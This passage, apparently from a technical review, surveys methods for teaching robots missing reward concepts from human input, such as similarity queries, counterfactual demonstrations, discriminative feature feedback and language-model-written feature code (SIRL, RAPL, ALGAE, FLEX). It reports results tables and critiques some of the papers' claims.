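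Evidence from another setting suggests that people reuse what others have taught. In *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017), 42 people built structures out of coloured blocks by typing commands. The program started with a small programming language, and users could define new phrases using existing ones. For example, one user could define "add palm tree" as a series of steps, and everyone else could then use the phrase.

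Over three days, the users built 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions. Of the last 10,000 commands they accepted, 85.9 per cent used taught language, though this includes phrases that people had defined for themselves. The researchers also paid bonuses to users whose definitions others used most. The definitions were exact instructions, so later users didn't inherit the errors of a trained classifier.

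Sharing definitions caused trouble when the researchers let people redefine basic words. Once "red" could mean several colours, every phrase built on it became ambiguous too, so they protected the original language from changes. For taught phrases, the program learned whose definitions each user tended to accept and ranked the possible meanings accordingly. Some pairs of users were highly compatible, while others consistently rejected each other's definitions.

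### When two people mean different things

PRESCA collects labels only when a concept is missing, so it has no step that would reveal that two people mean different things by the same phrase. Suppose one owner teaches the coffee arm that "close to the laptop" means within 20 centimetres. A second owner, who means within 40 centimetres, finds the phrase already on the list and asks the arm to avoid it. The arm then carries the cup past the laptop at a distance of 30 centimetres, which the second owner considers too close. Pooling equal numbers of labels from both owners wouldn't help, because half the labels between 20 and 40 centimetres would be yes and half no.

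Kambhampati and colleagues expect such differences to be small for everyday words, which they say people generally agree on. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) found more variation than this in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. They asked roughly 900 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and asked a similar number of people about politicians. When the same person saw a question twice, the two answers matched 88 per cent of the time, but two people agreed only about half the time. When the researchers grouped people by their answers, the chance that two people had the same concept ranged from about 14 to 70 per cent, depending on the animal.

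Participants were mostly unaware of this. They typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did. A second owner may therefore see no reason to check what the first meant.

These experiments measured how people compare animals, not which animals they would call a finch. People who disagree about what a finch resembles may still agree on which birds are finches. In a second experiment, nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but opinions differed on whether they are graceful. So the concept of a storage area with visible walls is probably safer to share between people than "close" or "tidy".

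*SYNAPSE* (Modak, Patton and colleagues, 2024) is designed for concepts that vary from person to person, such as a good place for a taxi to drop someone off. The user demonstrates a good spot and explains the choice in words. If the explanation contains a relation missing from the system's concept library, such as "in the way", the system prompts the user for its meaning and adds it. A language model turns the explanation into a program with the numbers left blank, and a solver chooses the numbers that best fit the demonstrations.

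The system thus learns from the words that a good spot is close to a door, and from the demonstrations how close it should be. It learned from 29 demonstrations where a robot should pull over in an emergency. On images from a different area, its predicted regions had an average overlap score of 74 per cent with the correct ones, compared with 64 per cent for the best alternative.

In another test, ten people taught the system how they liked a dinner table arranged, then rated the arrangements it produced for each of them. Everyone gave their highest average rating to the program learned from their own examples. This supports grounding concepts separately for each person, though doing so reduces the number of labels saved by sharing them. One compromise would be to share a concept's structure and adjust its numbers for each user. That is harder with PRESCA's classifiers, because a neural network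 has no single number for "how close".

The same word can also need a different grounding in a different environment. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "left of" in three Atari games. In *Kangaroo*, being left of a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same platform. In *Seaquest*, height doesn't matter, and in *Skiing*, the player has to be left of the midpoint between two flags. The system starts with a rough version of each concept from a language model and refines it by trial and error, using the game's reward instead of human labels.

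In a simplified version of *Kangaroo*, the agent averaged 910 points with one set of rough concepts and 3,625 after refining them, close to the 3,683 it scored with concepts written by experts. But some refined concepts were wrong. "On ladder" sometimes favoured the top platform wherever the ladder was, probably because reaching the top earned such a large reward. The game's reward shows which version of a concept helps the agent score, but that version may not match what a person means by the concept. In the PRESCA experiment, the original reward even encouraged the agent to do what the user wanted it to avoid.

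Other systems keep a person involved as the vocabulary grows. In *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019) found that people often use vague concepts when instructing a phone assistant. Their assistant asks for a definition, then asks again if the definition contains another unclear concept. In *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (2026), an assembly agent can learn an unknown concept from a definition, labelled examples or a demonstration. It then adds the concept to its vocabulary and keeps working until the teacher accepts the result, so the teacher can notice if the agent has misunderstood a word.

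## What can a contrast between two behaviours teach?

PRESCA works only if the user knows which concept is missing and has a name for it. A user who can't say what bothers them can often still tell which of two movements they prefer, or whether the two are equivalent. If the movements differ in only one respect, that respect probably matters if the user prefers one of them, and probably doesn't if the user considers them equivalent.

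Suppose the coffee arm makes the same movement twice. The first time, the laptop lies under the cup's path, and the second time it lies 40 centimetres to one side. The owner objects only to the first movement. Height, speed and tilt are identical, so the laptop's position is the likely reason.

Now suppose the second movement is also 20 centimetres lower and holds the cup more upright. The owner may have objected because of the laptop, the height, the tilt or any combination, which leaves seven explanations. In terms of reward weights, the answer shows only that the three differences, each multiplied by its weight, add up to an improvement. The owner may even dislike the lower path but accept it to protect the laptop.

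More contrasts can help identify which difference between the two behaviours matters. If exactly one of eight differences matters, three contrasts are enough to find it, because each can vary half of the remaining differences and hold the others fixed. But this requires a list of the possible differences and a way to change each one separately.

### Changing the scene and asking whether it matters

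*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, DFA, that has such a list and makes the changes itself. It is meant for robots that turn camera images directly into actions, without using a reward. In the paper's example, a factory has trained a home robot on ceramic and metal mugs, and the robot crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner sees the crash but can't tell whether the glass, the coffee table or the mug's location caused it.

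DFA works in five steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and the user judges whether it failed.
2. After a failure, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
3. The program edits the scene, for instance by turning the glass mug into a ceramic one, and computes what the robot would have done. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot's actions match the user's.
4. The user sees the failure next to the successful version, known as a counterfactual demonstration, and decides whether the edited concept should matter for the task.
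5. If it shouldn't, the program copies the user's demonstration once for every possible value of that concept, keeps the actions the same, and trains the robot on the copies.

In step 3, the program minimises the number of changed concepts under the condition that

|a_t^cf − a_t^h| < ε at every step t

where a_t^h is the user's action, a_t^cf is the robot's action in the edited scene, and ε is a small tolerance. The edit therefore identifies what the robot reacted to, which may not be what the person cares about. That information comes only from step 4. One owner may want the robot to treat all mugs alike, while another thinks of the glass one as a cup and wants it left alone.

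The copies in step 5, a form of data augmentation, save the user a lot of work. In one test environment, a simulated arm put one object on another, and the objects came in 81 colours, so a user who marked colour as irrelevant turned one demonstration into 81.

In a pilot study, five people tried to choose the relevant concepts in this environment without seeing any counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. Two chose too many because they weren't sure how the concepts would affect the robot. The other three chose too few. When they were told to put an object on a blue pan, they selected the target's colour but not its shape, because the target in front of them was a pan and they didn't imagine it could be anything else.

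The main study collected 240 answers from 20 people across three simulated environments. The experimenters set the goals, and a program supplied the demonstrations. Participants identified the concept behind a failure significantly more often when they saw a counterfactual than when they saw only the failure, and the gain was largest for the arm, which had by far the most concepts. When the goal depended on the edited concept, as in "go to the blue object", participants recognised this 79 per cent of the time. Failing to recognise it is a serious mistake, because the program then trains the robot to ignore something the user cares about.

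More accurate answers also led to better robots after training, which the researchers simulated by augmenting the right concept as often as participants had identified it.

DFA depends on its list of concepts and on an image editor that can change each of them. Its search is also exhaustive, and with four objects, 29 shapes and 81 colours, there are 432 ways to change one property and about 79,000 ways to change two. DFA can teach a robot to ignore a listed concept, but it can't supply a concept the list lacks. If no edit on the list repairs the behaviour, the user learns only that the cause lies elsewhere.

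### Asking which two of three are alike

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) don't use a list. Their robot shows a person three trajectories and asks which two are most similar. They chose this question because people are better at comparing similarities than at deciding whether two things are similar.

Suppose two of the trajectories take different routes but both stay low and far from the laptop. The third follows almost the same route as the first but crosses the laptop. An owner who pairs the first two shows that the shape of the route matters less than something else that those two share and the third lacks.

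A neural network φ turns each trajectory ξ into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The distance between two trajectories is the squared distance between their embeddings:

d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²

If the person pairs A with P and leaves out N, training lowers the triplet loss:

L(A, P, N) = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

The margin α sets how much farther from A the odd one out, N, must be than P for the loss to reach zero. Because A and P are interchangeable, the program also adds L(P, A, N).

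For example, suppose the embedding is a single number and α is 0.1. If A is at 0.2, P at 0.5 and N at 0.6, the two losses are 0.03 and 0.18. The second is larger because N is much too close to P. If training moves N to 1.0, both losses drop to zero and this answer has no further effect.

To learn a reward, the robot then asks which of two trajectories the person prefers, and trains a second network to turn embeddings into rewards. The similarity answers are not supposed to depend on these preferences. For example, an owner may want a full mug far from the laptop but an espresso cup close to it, to leave the rest of the table free. Both rewards depend on the distance to the laptop, so the robot can use the same representation to learn both.

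The researchers first used simulated teachers, which judged trajectories by four features and paired those that were most similar on them. In one test, a simulated arm's trajectories had 21 states of 97 numbers each, or 2,037 inputs. After 1,000 similarity questions, the embedding predicted the four true features better than any alternative, and rewards built on it predicted new preferences better. After 100 questions, the embedding was no better than an untrained network.

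Surprisingly, the untrained network was often a better basis for learning a new reward than networks trained on the same number of preference questions. The trained networks had apparently picked up coincidences in the data, which biased their representations in the wrong direction and made them less useful than a random one.

Ten people, most with a technical background, then each answered 100 similarity questions about an arm for which two features mattered, height above the table and distance from the laptop. The embedding trained on their pooled answers predicted those features about twice as well as an untrained network. It also improved predictions of each person's preferences, though by much less than in simulation. An embedding trained without one person's similarity answers predicted that person's preferences almost as well, so people may be able to share the work of teaching.

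On the flat display, how alike some trajectories looked depended on the viewpoint, which made them hard to compare. Some participants also didn't know how to trade off the two features. For example, one trajectory might be low and near the laptop, a second high and near it, and a third high and far away. The second is near the laptop like the first, and high like the third. A simulated teacher can calculate which pair is more similar, but a person has to decide whether closeness to the laptop or height matters more, and this may bring back the preferences the question was meant to leave out. Contextual feature queries avoid the trade-off by asking about one named feature at a time.

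The experimenters had also described both features beforehand. As Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, this nearly "engineered" the representation they were trying to measure, so the study doesn't show that similarity questions can uncover a concept nobody has mentioned.

### Ranking camera videos

SIRL's inputs were exact positions and angles. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to camera images with a method called RAPL. RAPL retrains only the last layer of a vision network already trained on a large collection of photographs. That layer reduces each image to 32 numbers.

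The person ranks three videos from best to worst, and the program assumes that the second-best resembles the best one more than the worst does. If i, j and k are the videos in order, training raises the probability

P = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

This question is about preference, so the representation learned from the answers suits one person's preferences for one task. SIRL is meant to learn a representation that also works for other preferences.

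The program measures the distance d between two videos with optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to those of the other so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. Suppose each video has two frames and each frame counts for half. If the two first frames differ by 0.1 and the two second frames by 0.2, matching them in order gives a total of 0.15. If the crossed pairs differ by 0.8 and 0.7, matching those gives 0.75, so the program matches the frames in order.

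The same calculation supplies the reward. The program matches the robot's video to an expert's, and the reward for each frame is the negative of that frame's share of the total mismatch. This needs no separately trained reward network, so all the human rankings can be used to train the representation.

In simulation, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. Using a reward that RAPL learned from 150 rankings by a simulated person, the arm succeeded in about 70 per cent of attempts, about as often as with the true reward. With a standard method that learns the reward directly from the same rankings, it succeeded in about 10 per cent at most, and doubling the rankings to 300 helped only slightly. Heat maps showed that the standard method relied partly on the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL relied mainly on the objects and the goal.

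RAPL had an advantage here because its reward also used ten expert demonstrations. But other vision networks using the same matching method and demonstrations succeeded no more than about 10 per cent of the time, so the retrained representation must account for much of the difference. With only 25 rankings, RAPL succeeded about 45 per cent of the time. The camera images affected only the reward in these tests, since the program that chose the robot's actions received exact positions.

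Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, used a real robot arm and a real person's rankings. The person wanted the arm to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of crisps by its edges, and pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. For each task, the arm first learned from 100 demonstrations that mixed good and bad ways of doing it. RAPL then learned from 20 rankings, generated 200 more itself, and used those to retrain the arm.

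The person judged the arm's behaviour in 15 arrangements of each task. The table gives the share they judged good:

| Task | Before retraining | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 60 rankings | 100 rankings made by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bag of crisps | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

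Tian and colleagues conclude that RAPL performs about as well as learning from the hand-made rankings, with a fifth of the human input. But with 15 trials, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, and RAPL was clearly behind on the fork. On the bag of crisps, a representation trained without any human rankings reached 0.6. RAPL's advantage over learning a reward directly from the same 20 rankings is larger and appears in all three tasks. As with PCB's generated labels, any mistake in RAPL's representation carries over into the 200 generated rankings.

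### What people explore and what they ignore

Similarity questions and rankings are extra work for someone who only wants the robot to behave differently. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) instead extract contrasts from what people already do when they customise a robot. Their method, CLEA, treats the options a person tries out as similar to one another and different from those they pass over.

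Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find things in a room. They chose a video, a sound and a head movement for each of four messages, such as "I am searching" and "I have the item". They chose from a database of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. A search page displayed up to 100 options at once, and participants could play any of them on the robot. Each participant tried about 73 options and spent an average of 9 seconds on each. Another part of the interface asked them to pick their favourite of three options, which took 27 seconds per question.

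CLEA forms triplets of two explored options and one ignored option, or two ignored and one explored, and trains on them with the same triplet loss as SIRL. If a participant plays 5 of 100 sounds, 22,325 of the 23,275 possible triplets treat two ignored sounds as similar. That assumption is crude, because a person may skip a siren and a piano chord for unrelated reasons. Participants also tried many options that had little to do with the signal they were designing, just to find out what the robot could do.

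The data were still useful for predicting other people's choices. A new group of 42 participants ranked options, and the researchers tested how well different representations predicted their choices. For videos and sounds, CLEA combined with an autoencoder predicted them best. For head movements, CLEA with and without the autoencoder tied with an untrained network.

The researchers also tried a simpler reward, a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, with five embedding sizes for each kind of signal. Some version of CLEA came first in 13 of the 15 cases, but CLEA without any autoencoder came first in only one. Exploration therefore seems to work best when added to what a network can learn from the signals themselves.

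People's choices can separate head movements that an autoencoder places close together. A frightened gesture and an excited one may move the joints in almost the same way, and an autoencoder only has to reproduce the movement. People interpret the two gestures very differently, and the triplets push them apart. No one told the participants what to prefer, so the study did not have to describe the features in advance. But it depends on the participants' curiosity, and Dennler and colleagues expect people who already know their robot well to explore less.

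### Asking people to name the difference

A person who notices a contrast may also be able to name it. In *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015) showed online workers three examples and asked for a feature that two share and the third lacks. Without a contrast, people tend to name obvious features. When ten workers tagged ten sign-language clips one at a time, their 33 tags mostly described the signer's hair, his clothes or the fact that he was gesturing, and every tag applied to all ten clips.

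Random sets of three have a similar weakness, because people keep noticing the same things. In the sign-language clips, 60 per cent of the answers were about whether the signer used one hand or two. After each answer, the researchers had other workers mark every example that had the named feature. The program then avoided any set of three in which a known feature separated one example from the other two. After 35 questions, this method had found 24.5 clearly different features on average, compared with 12.5 for random sets and 9 for tagging.

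In theory, the adaptive procedure's advantage in number of questions grows rapidly. Suppose there are 20 independent features, each present in half the examples, and an unlimited supply of examples. A random set of three examples splits on a given feature with probability 3/8, so the adaptive procedure needs at most 20 ÷ 3/8, or about 53, questions on average. Any procedure that fixes its questions in advance needs at least about 7,500. Neither figure includes the labelling.

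Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, study a teacher who names a difference only when the learner makes a mistake. In their example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a "mammal" and gives a horse as the most similar animal it has seen. The teacher corrects the label to "fish" and names a feature that separates the two animals, "lives in water". This feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses, not all fish from all mammals.

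The learner keeps a list of rules, each tied to an animal it has seen, and a default answer for anything that fits no rule. If the default answer is wrong, the learner adds a rule with the feature the teacher named. If a rule gives the wrong answer, the learner narrows it by adding "and not" the named feature. In one run on a data set of 101 animals, the learner added a rule after seeing a worm that animals without a backbone are "other". When this rule misclassified a termite, the teacher named "six legs", and the learner changed the rule to "no backbone and not six legs". The learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly, although the simulated teacher picked features at random from those that separated the two animals.

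If the examples fall into m groups, and a single feature separates any two groups with different labels, the learner makes at most m² mistakes. The proof counts conditions:

- Every mistake adds exactly one condition, either as a new rule or within an old one.
- There are at most m rules, because no two rules ever stand for the same group.
- A rule has at most m conditions. It starts with one, and each later condition permanently excludes at least one of the other m − 1 groups.

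Suppose the coffee arm's owner rejects cup positions above the laptop and in front of their face, and accepts all others. That makes three groups, so an arm that can compute both features makes at most nine mistakes. The limit stays the same even if the arm has a million other features, because the teacher points out the ones that matter. This limit is close to the best possible for this algorithm, which can make (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes in the worst case with m groups. If the teacher uses only k different features, the limit is km.

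In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) construct a problem in which a learner that receives only labels may make any number of mistakes, while one that also receives named features never needs to make more than one.

These guarantees assume a teacher who never errs. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) proves that even with an imperfect teacher, the limit on mistakes need not depend on the number of features. But *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) notes that each exception to the teacher's own scheme raises those earlier limits substantially. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that some of this increase is unavoidable. For some problems that a learner can master after a few mistakes with a perfect teacher, no algorithm can guarantee that the damage from a fallible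 teacher becomes negligible over time.

### Named features and unnamed representations

Discriminative feature feedback helps a learner find the right feature among the many it already has, but doesn't add new ones. The learner in the seahorse example already has a function that computes "lives in water" for any animal. If the owner of the coffee arm names "above the laptop" and the arm has no function for it, the arm can't evaluate the phrase and the proof doesn't apply.

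SIRL, RAPL and CLEA can add a concept that the reward features lack, because they work from raw states, images or sounds. The arm's two original features could not distinguish a cup over the laptop from a cup over bare table, but these methods can give the two different embeddings, so the reward can depend on the difference. The examples must vary in the relevant way. If every trajectory passes the laptop at the same distance, the arm cannot learn from people's answers that the laptop matters.

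The concept these methods add has no name, and usually no single number in the embedding corresponds to it. Suppose one network has learned closeness to the laptop, l, and height, h, while a second returns (l + h)/√2 and (h − l)/√2. Both networks give the same distances between trajectories, and therefore the same triplet loss, so no similarity answer can favour either one. A reward can use either network, because subtracting the second network's second number from its first and dividing by √2 gives l. But neither of those numbers alone measures closeness to the laptop, so an owner can't inspect it directly or tell the arm to disregard the laptop today.

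In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues conclude that a more structured representation, such as a set of explicit features, generally improves alignment but requires more human effort.

Zou and colleagues' method comes closest of those here to adding a concept in the full sense. The contrast leads a person to notice and name a feature nobody had listed, and other people label the examples that have it. But those labels cover only the examples in the collection, so an agent still has to train a classifier on them to recognise the feature in a new scene, as in ordinary labelling. ALGAE gives the contrast to a language model instead of a person.

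A person can also use labels to name part of an unnamed representation. To test SIRL, the researchers took trajectories with known values for each true feature and fitted a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers to those values. An owner could similarly label some trajectories as close to the laptop or not. If the embedding already contains the concept, the agent only has to learn a few weights from those labels, instead of a whole network.

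## How do words become a reward feature?

In Zou and colleagues' experiments, people named the feature that set one example apart, and other people then marked every example that had it. A language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) can make this marking unnecessary if the agent's state consists of numbers with known meanings. The model can take the phrase "distance to the laptop" and a description of the state and write a short program that computes that distance in any scene, and that program is the taught feature.

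### From a sentence to a function

Suppose the coffee arm has features for height and distance to the goal, and its owner types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, a system that sends this sentence to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, along with the original instruction, any earlier corrections, a description of the scene and a list of the current features.

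GPT-4o first has to judge whether those features already cover the complaint. The prompt points out that the program that computes the reward will receive only feature values and none of the owner's words. If the list already has a laptop feature, GPT-4o should reply that no new feature is needed. Otherwise it names one, and a second prompt asks for the code. A simplified version might look like this:

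```python
def near_laptop(scene, path, margin=0.3):
    total = 0.0
    for state in path:
        d = horizontal_distance(state.hand, scene["laptop"].position)
        total += max(0.0, margin - d)
    return total
```

This is the laptop feature from the first example, added up over every state along the path.

The function has no weight yet. As with other taught features, inverse reinforcement learning sets the weight, including its sign, from demonstrations. An owner who wanted the cup beside the laptop could use the same function, and its weight would be positive.

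Anyone who can read code can check that this feature refers to the laptop, which they couldn't do by reading the unnamed numbers in an embedding like SIRL's.

### Finding the missing feature without a complaint

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, presented an earlier system, ALGAE, in which the owner doesn't have to complain at all. The owner demonstrates the task, and GPT-4o proposes what the robot's features lack. The system works in a loop:

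1. The program fits weights to the current features and plans the best path under them.
2. It gives GPT-4o the demonstrated path and the robot's path as raw numbers, along with a short description of the task and the scene. The prompt states which path is correct and asks for the one feature that best explains the difference.
3. GPT-4o writes code for the feature, and the program adds it to the list.
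4. The program fits the weights again and plans a new path.
5. If the new path is close enough to the demonstration, the loop ends. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

The robot's path is already the best it can find with its current features, so a large difference between that path and the owner's suggests that a feature is missing. If the owner's path curves around the laptop and the robot's goes straight over it, the demonstration alone could mean either that the owner is avoiding the laptop or that the owner likes curves. GPT-4o's training text makes avoiding the laptop a much more likely explanation when the task is carrying coffee.

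The researchers tested ALGAE on three small grids, where the agent had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or reach water, and on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. After training, they moved either the goal or the relevant object. For example, a reward that penalized the left side of the table instead of closeness to the laptop would fail once the laptop was on the right.

They compared ALGAE with two ways of using the language model without a demonstrated contrast. In one, it proposed all the features at once and demonstrations set the weights. In the other, it proposed the weights too. A further method trained a network on the raw state. The table gives the normalized reward on the arm in the tests with moved objects:

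| Missing feature | ALGAE | All features at once | Features and weights from the model | Network on raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Cup orientation | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

On the grids, ALGAE scored at least 0.99 in every test. On the arm, it was far ahead on the laptop feature but no better than the language model alone on the person feature. When the goal moved instead, the language model alone scored slightly higher on the person feature, at 0.67 against 0.66. Peng and colleagues slightly overstate these results when they write that ALGAE outperformed the alternatives on every feature. The network trained on the raw state did about as well as a random path, so it had learned almost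 nothing useful from the coincidences in its few demonstrations.

ALGAE could also find two missing features one after the other, such as the laptop and the cup's orientation, and its reward rose with each round. The researchers also tried it on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations per task. Spot had to approach a watering can, hold it at the right height above a plant pot, and carry a wet rag without passing over a textbook. ALGAE outperformed the language model alone by more on Spot than in simulation. In a cluttered room, the language model without a contrast proposed features for the robot's position relative to every object, including objects that didn't matter.

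In the simulated experiments, the program decided whether to stop by comparing the two paths using the true features, including the one the robot lacked. A robot in a kitchen would not have access to those true features. Nobody told GPT-4o which feature was missing, but the program could use this comparison to detect when one was. The paper's claim that ALGAE can recognise missing features without any human input therefore goes beyond what these experiments tested.

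A coffee arm that ran the test with its own two features would stop adding features too early, because a path over the laptop and a detour around it can have the same heights and distances to the goal. If it compared raw positions instead, it might keep adding features to explain differences that the owner doesn't care about. Peng and colleagues say a person would ideally judge the robot's behaviour, but they leave that test to future work.

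The prompts also narrowed the search to a few candidates, so a sensible guess had a good chance of being right. For the robot arm, they described a fragile ceramic cup at risk of slipping, and besides the robot and its cup, the scene contained only a table, a laptop and a person.

### Adding, generalising and masking

ALGAE only adds features to its list. FLEX also starts by adding a feature if one is missing, but then runs two more operations on the list.

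To generalise, GPT-4o first writes out the intent behind the correction, such as protecting electronic devices from spills. It then widens any feature that intent applies to and rewrites the code. The new function goes through every object with the property "electronic" and averages the results, instead of looking up only the laptop. A separate system, GIFT, specialises in this step. To mask, GPT-4o returns 1 for each feature the reward needs and 0 for each one it doesn't. Masking comes last so that it applies to the final features.

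The researchers built seven scenarios on a nine-by-nine grid to test whether all of this is necessary. In the kitchen version, the correction was always "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The robot's starting features varied, so the right response needed a different combination of edits each time. For example, a robot that started with features for the goal and the fridge might have to add a stove feature, widen it to cover all heat sources, including a hot kettle, and drop the fridge feature.

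They compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that starts from a long list and removes features, and with a single unstructured prompt that asks for the whole new list at once. All four used GPT-4o. The normalized rewards were:

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Long list, then remove | One unstructured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
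| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add, generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add, mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask, generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The unstructured prompt was erratic, scoring 0.64 when the robot needed only one more feature and 0.99 when it also had to drop one. Since the language model was the same throughout, breaking the job into separate questions evidently helped. But the researchers designed the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, and the unstructured prompt never mentioned widening or removing features. A single prompt that described all three operations might have done much better.

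In a separate check with 105 trials per operation, GPT-4o made the wrong edit in 8.6 per cent of trials when adding, 5.7 per cent when generalising and 3.8 per cent when masking. If the errors were independent, GPT-4o would get all three operations right for about 83 per cent of corrections, and would handle five corrections in a row without error about 39 per cent of the time. The robot can still behave well despite these errors, because some do little harm and a later correction can repair others.

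### When corrections pile up

Redundant features can cause harm even if they are all accurate. Suppose successive corrections have left the arm with one feature for the laptop and another for electronic devices. While the laptop is the only device on the table, both features have the same value in every state, so demonstrations can determine only the sum of their weights. If the sum should be −10, the arm may give the laptop feature −10 and the electronics feature 0. It will then behave well around the laptop but apply no penalty if a phone replaces it. FLEX avoids this problem because the wider feature replaces the narrow one.

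To study the build-up, the researchers gave a simulated arm five corrections in a row and changed the objects on the table between them. In the coffee version, the sequence was:

1. The user sees only a bowl, wrongly thinks it matters, and says "Go near the bowl." The robot adds a bowl feature.
2. A laptop appears, and the user says not to spill on it. The robot adds a laptop feature.
3. The bowl now overlaps the laptop, so one feature pulls the arm in while the other pushes it away. The user says to ignore the bowl, and the robot masks that feature.
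4. A phone overlaps the laptop. Avoiding the laptop also keeps the coffee away from the phone, so the user is satisfied.
5. The laptop is gone and the phone remains. The user says not to spill on the phone either, and the robot has to widen its laptop feature to all electronics.

Two other versions involved a lit candle near flammable objects and a bowling ball near fragile ones. After each correction, the researchers tested the robot's features on all five stages. FLEX reached the true reward after one or two corrections and then stayed close to it, presumably because it often widened a feature before the scene required it. The other methods needed more corrections, and their performance declined as they accumulated spurious features.

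In the user study, 12 people, five of them new to robots, each gave five typed corrections to FLEX, ALGAE and the long-list method. They watched the robot's current path alongside a goal path and described what should change. On seven-point scales, they rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. Compared with the long-list method, FLEX rated significantly higher only for understanding intent. FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

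Participants watched the robot only in simulation because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. Experts thus provided the evidence for how to weight a concept that ordinary users had supplied, as in the FERL study, where an expert's corrections set the weights of novices' features.

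### Choosing among things the agent can already detect

Some systems use words to select from a list of known elements instead of writing new features. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes LGA, a system that does this for robots that copy demonstrated actions from camera images. If the user asks for something that can hold water, GPT-4 labels each of 29 object types and 81 colours as relevant or not. LGA then blanks out everything in the image except the relevant objects, and the robot learns from what is left.

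LGA worked about as well as selections that 18 people had typed in. A robot trained on scenes with either a tomato or an apple could also respond to "Bring me a fruit", a command that wasn't in its training. But the system depends on software that finds and describes the objects. In trials with Spot, most failures occurred because that software detected an object but described it badly.

LGA also misses any preference the user leaves unsaid. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, added a step that looks for these hidden preferences. Suppose someone demonstrating "throw away the can" walks straight across a shirt on the floor but detours around a drill. The instruction can't explain the detour because it is the same both times. The program tells GPT-4 how the two scenes differ and asks for possible preferences, each with a probability. After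 demonstrations with a drill, the Spot robot also avoided a laptop, which had not appeared in training.

If no explanation stands out, the program asks the user. It does so when the probabilities of the explanations have an entropy above 1.0, where entropy measures how spread out they are. Four equally likely explanations exceed this threshold, but two explanations at 90 and 10 per cent do not.

For nine widely shared preferences, such as avoiding hot objects, the extra step tended to improve the robot's success rate, though the improvement was significant for only four. Twelve people also described personal preferences, such as a favourite food, and robots that used their answers did better than robots that relied on GPT-4's best guess. This system uses only the fact that the behaviour changed, so it can't learn from the detour how much distance to keep.

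Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, applied selection to rewards that a network computes from the raw state. Their state has 19 numbers for the positions of the hand, laptop, person and table and the orientation of the hand. GPT-4o marks the numbers that matter for an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The network still receives all 19, but training penalises any change in the reward when random noise alters an unmarked number:

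L_mask = Σ |r(s with noise in number j) − r(s)|, over all unmarked j

This penalty is more robust to marking mistakes than deleting the unmarked numbers. If GPT-4o overlooks a relevant number, the network can still learn to use it from the demonstrations. In the experiments, deletion worked well when the marks were perfect but poorly when GPT-4o made them.

### Reasons and comparisons in the user's own words

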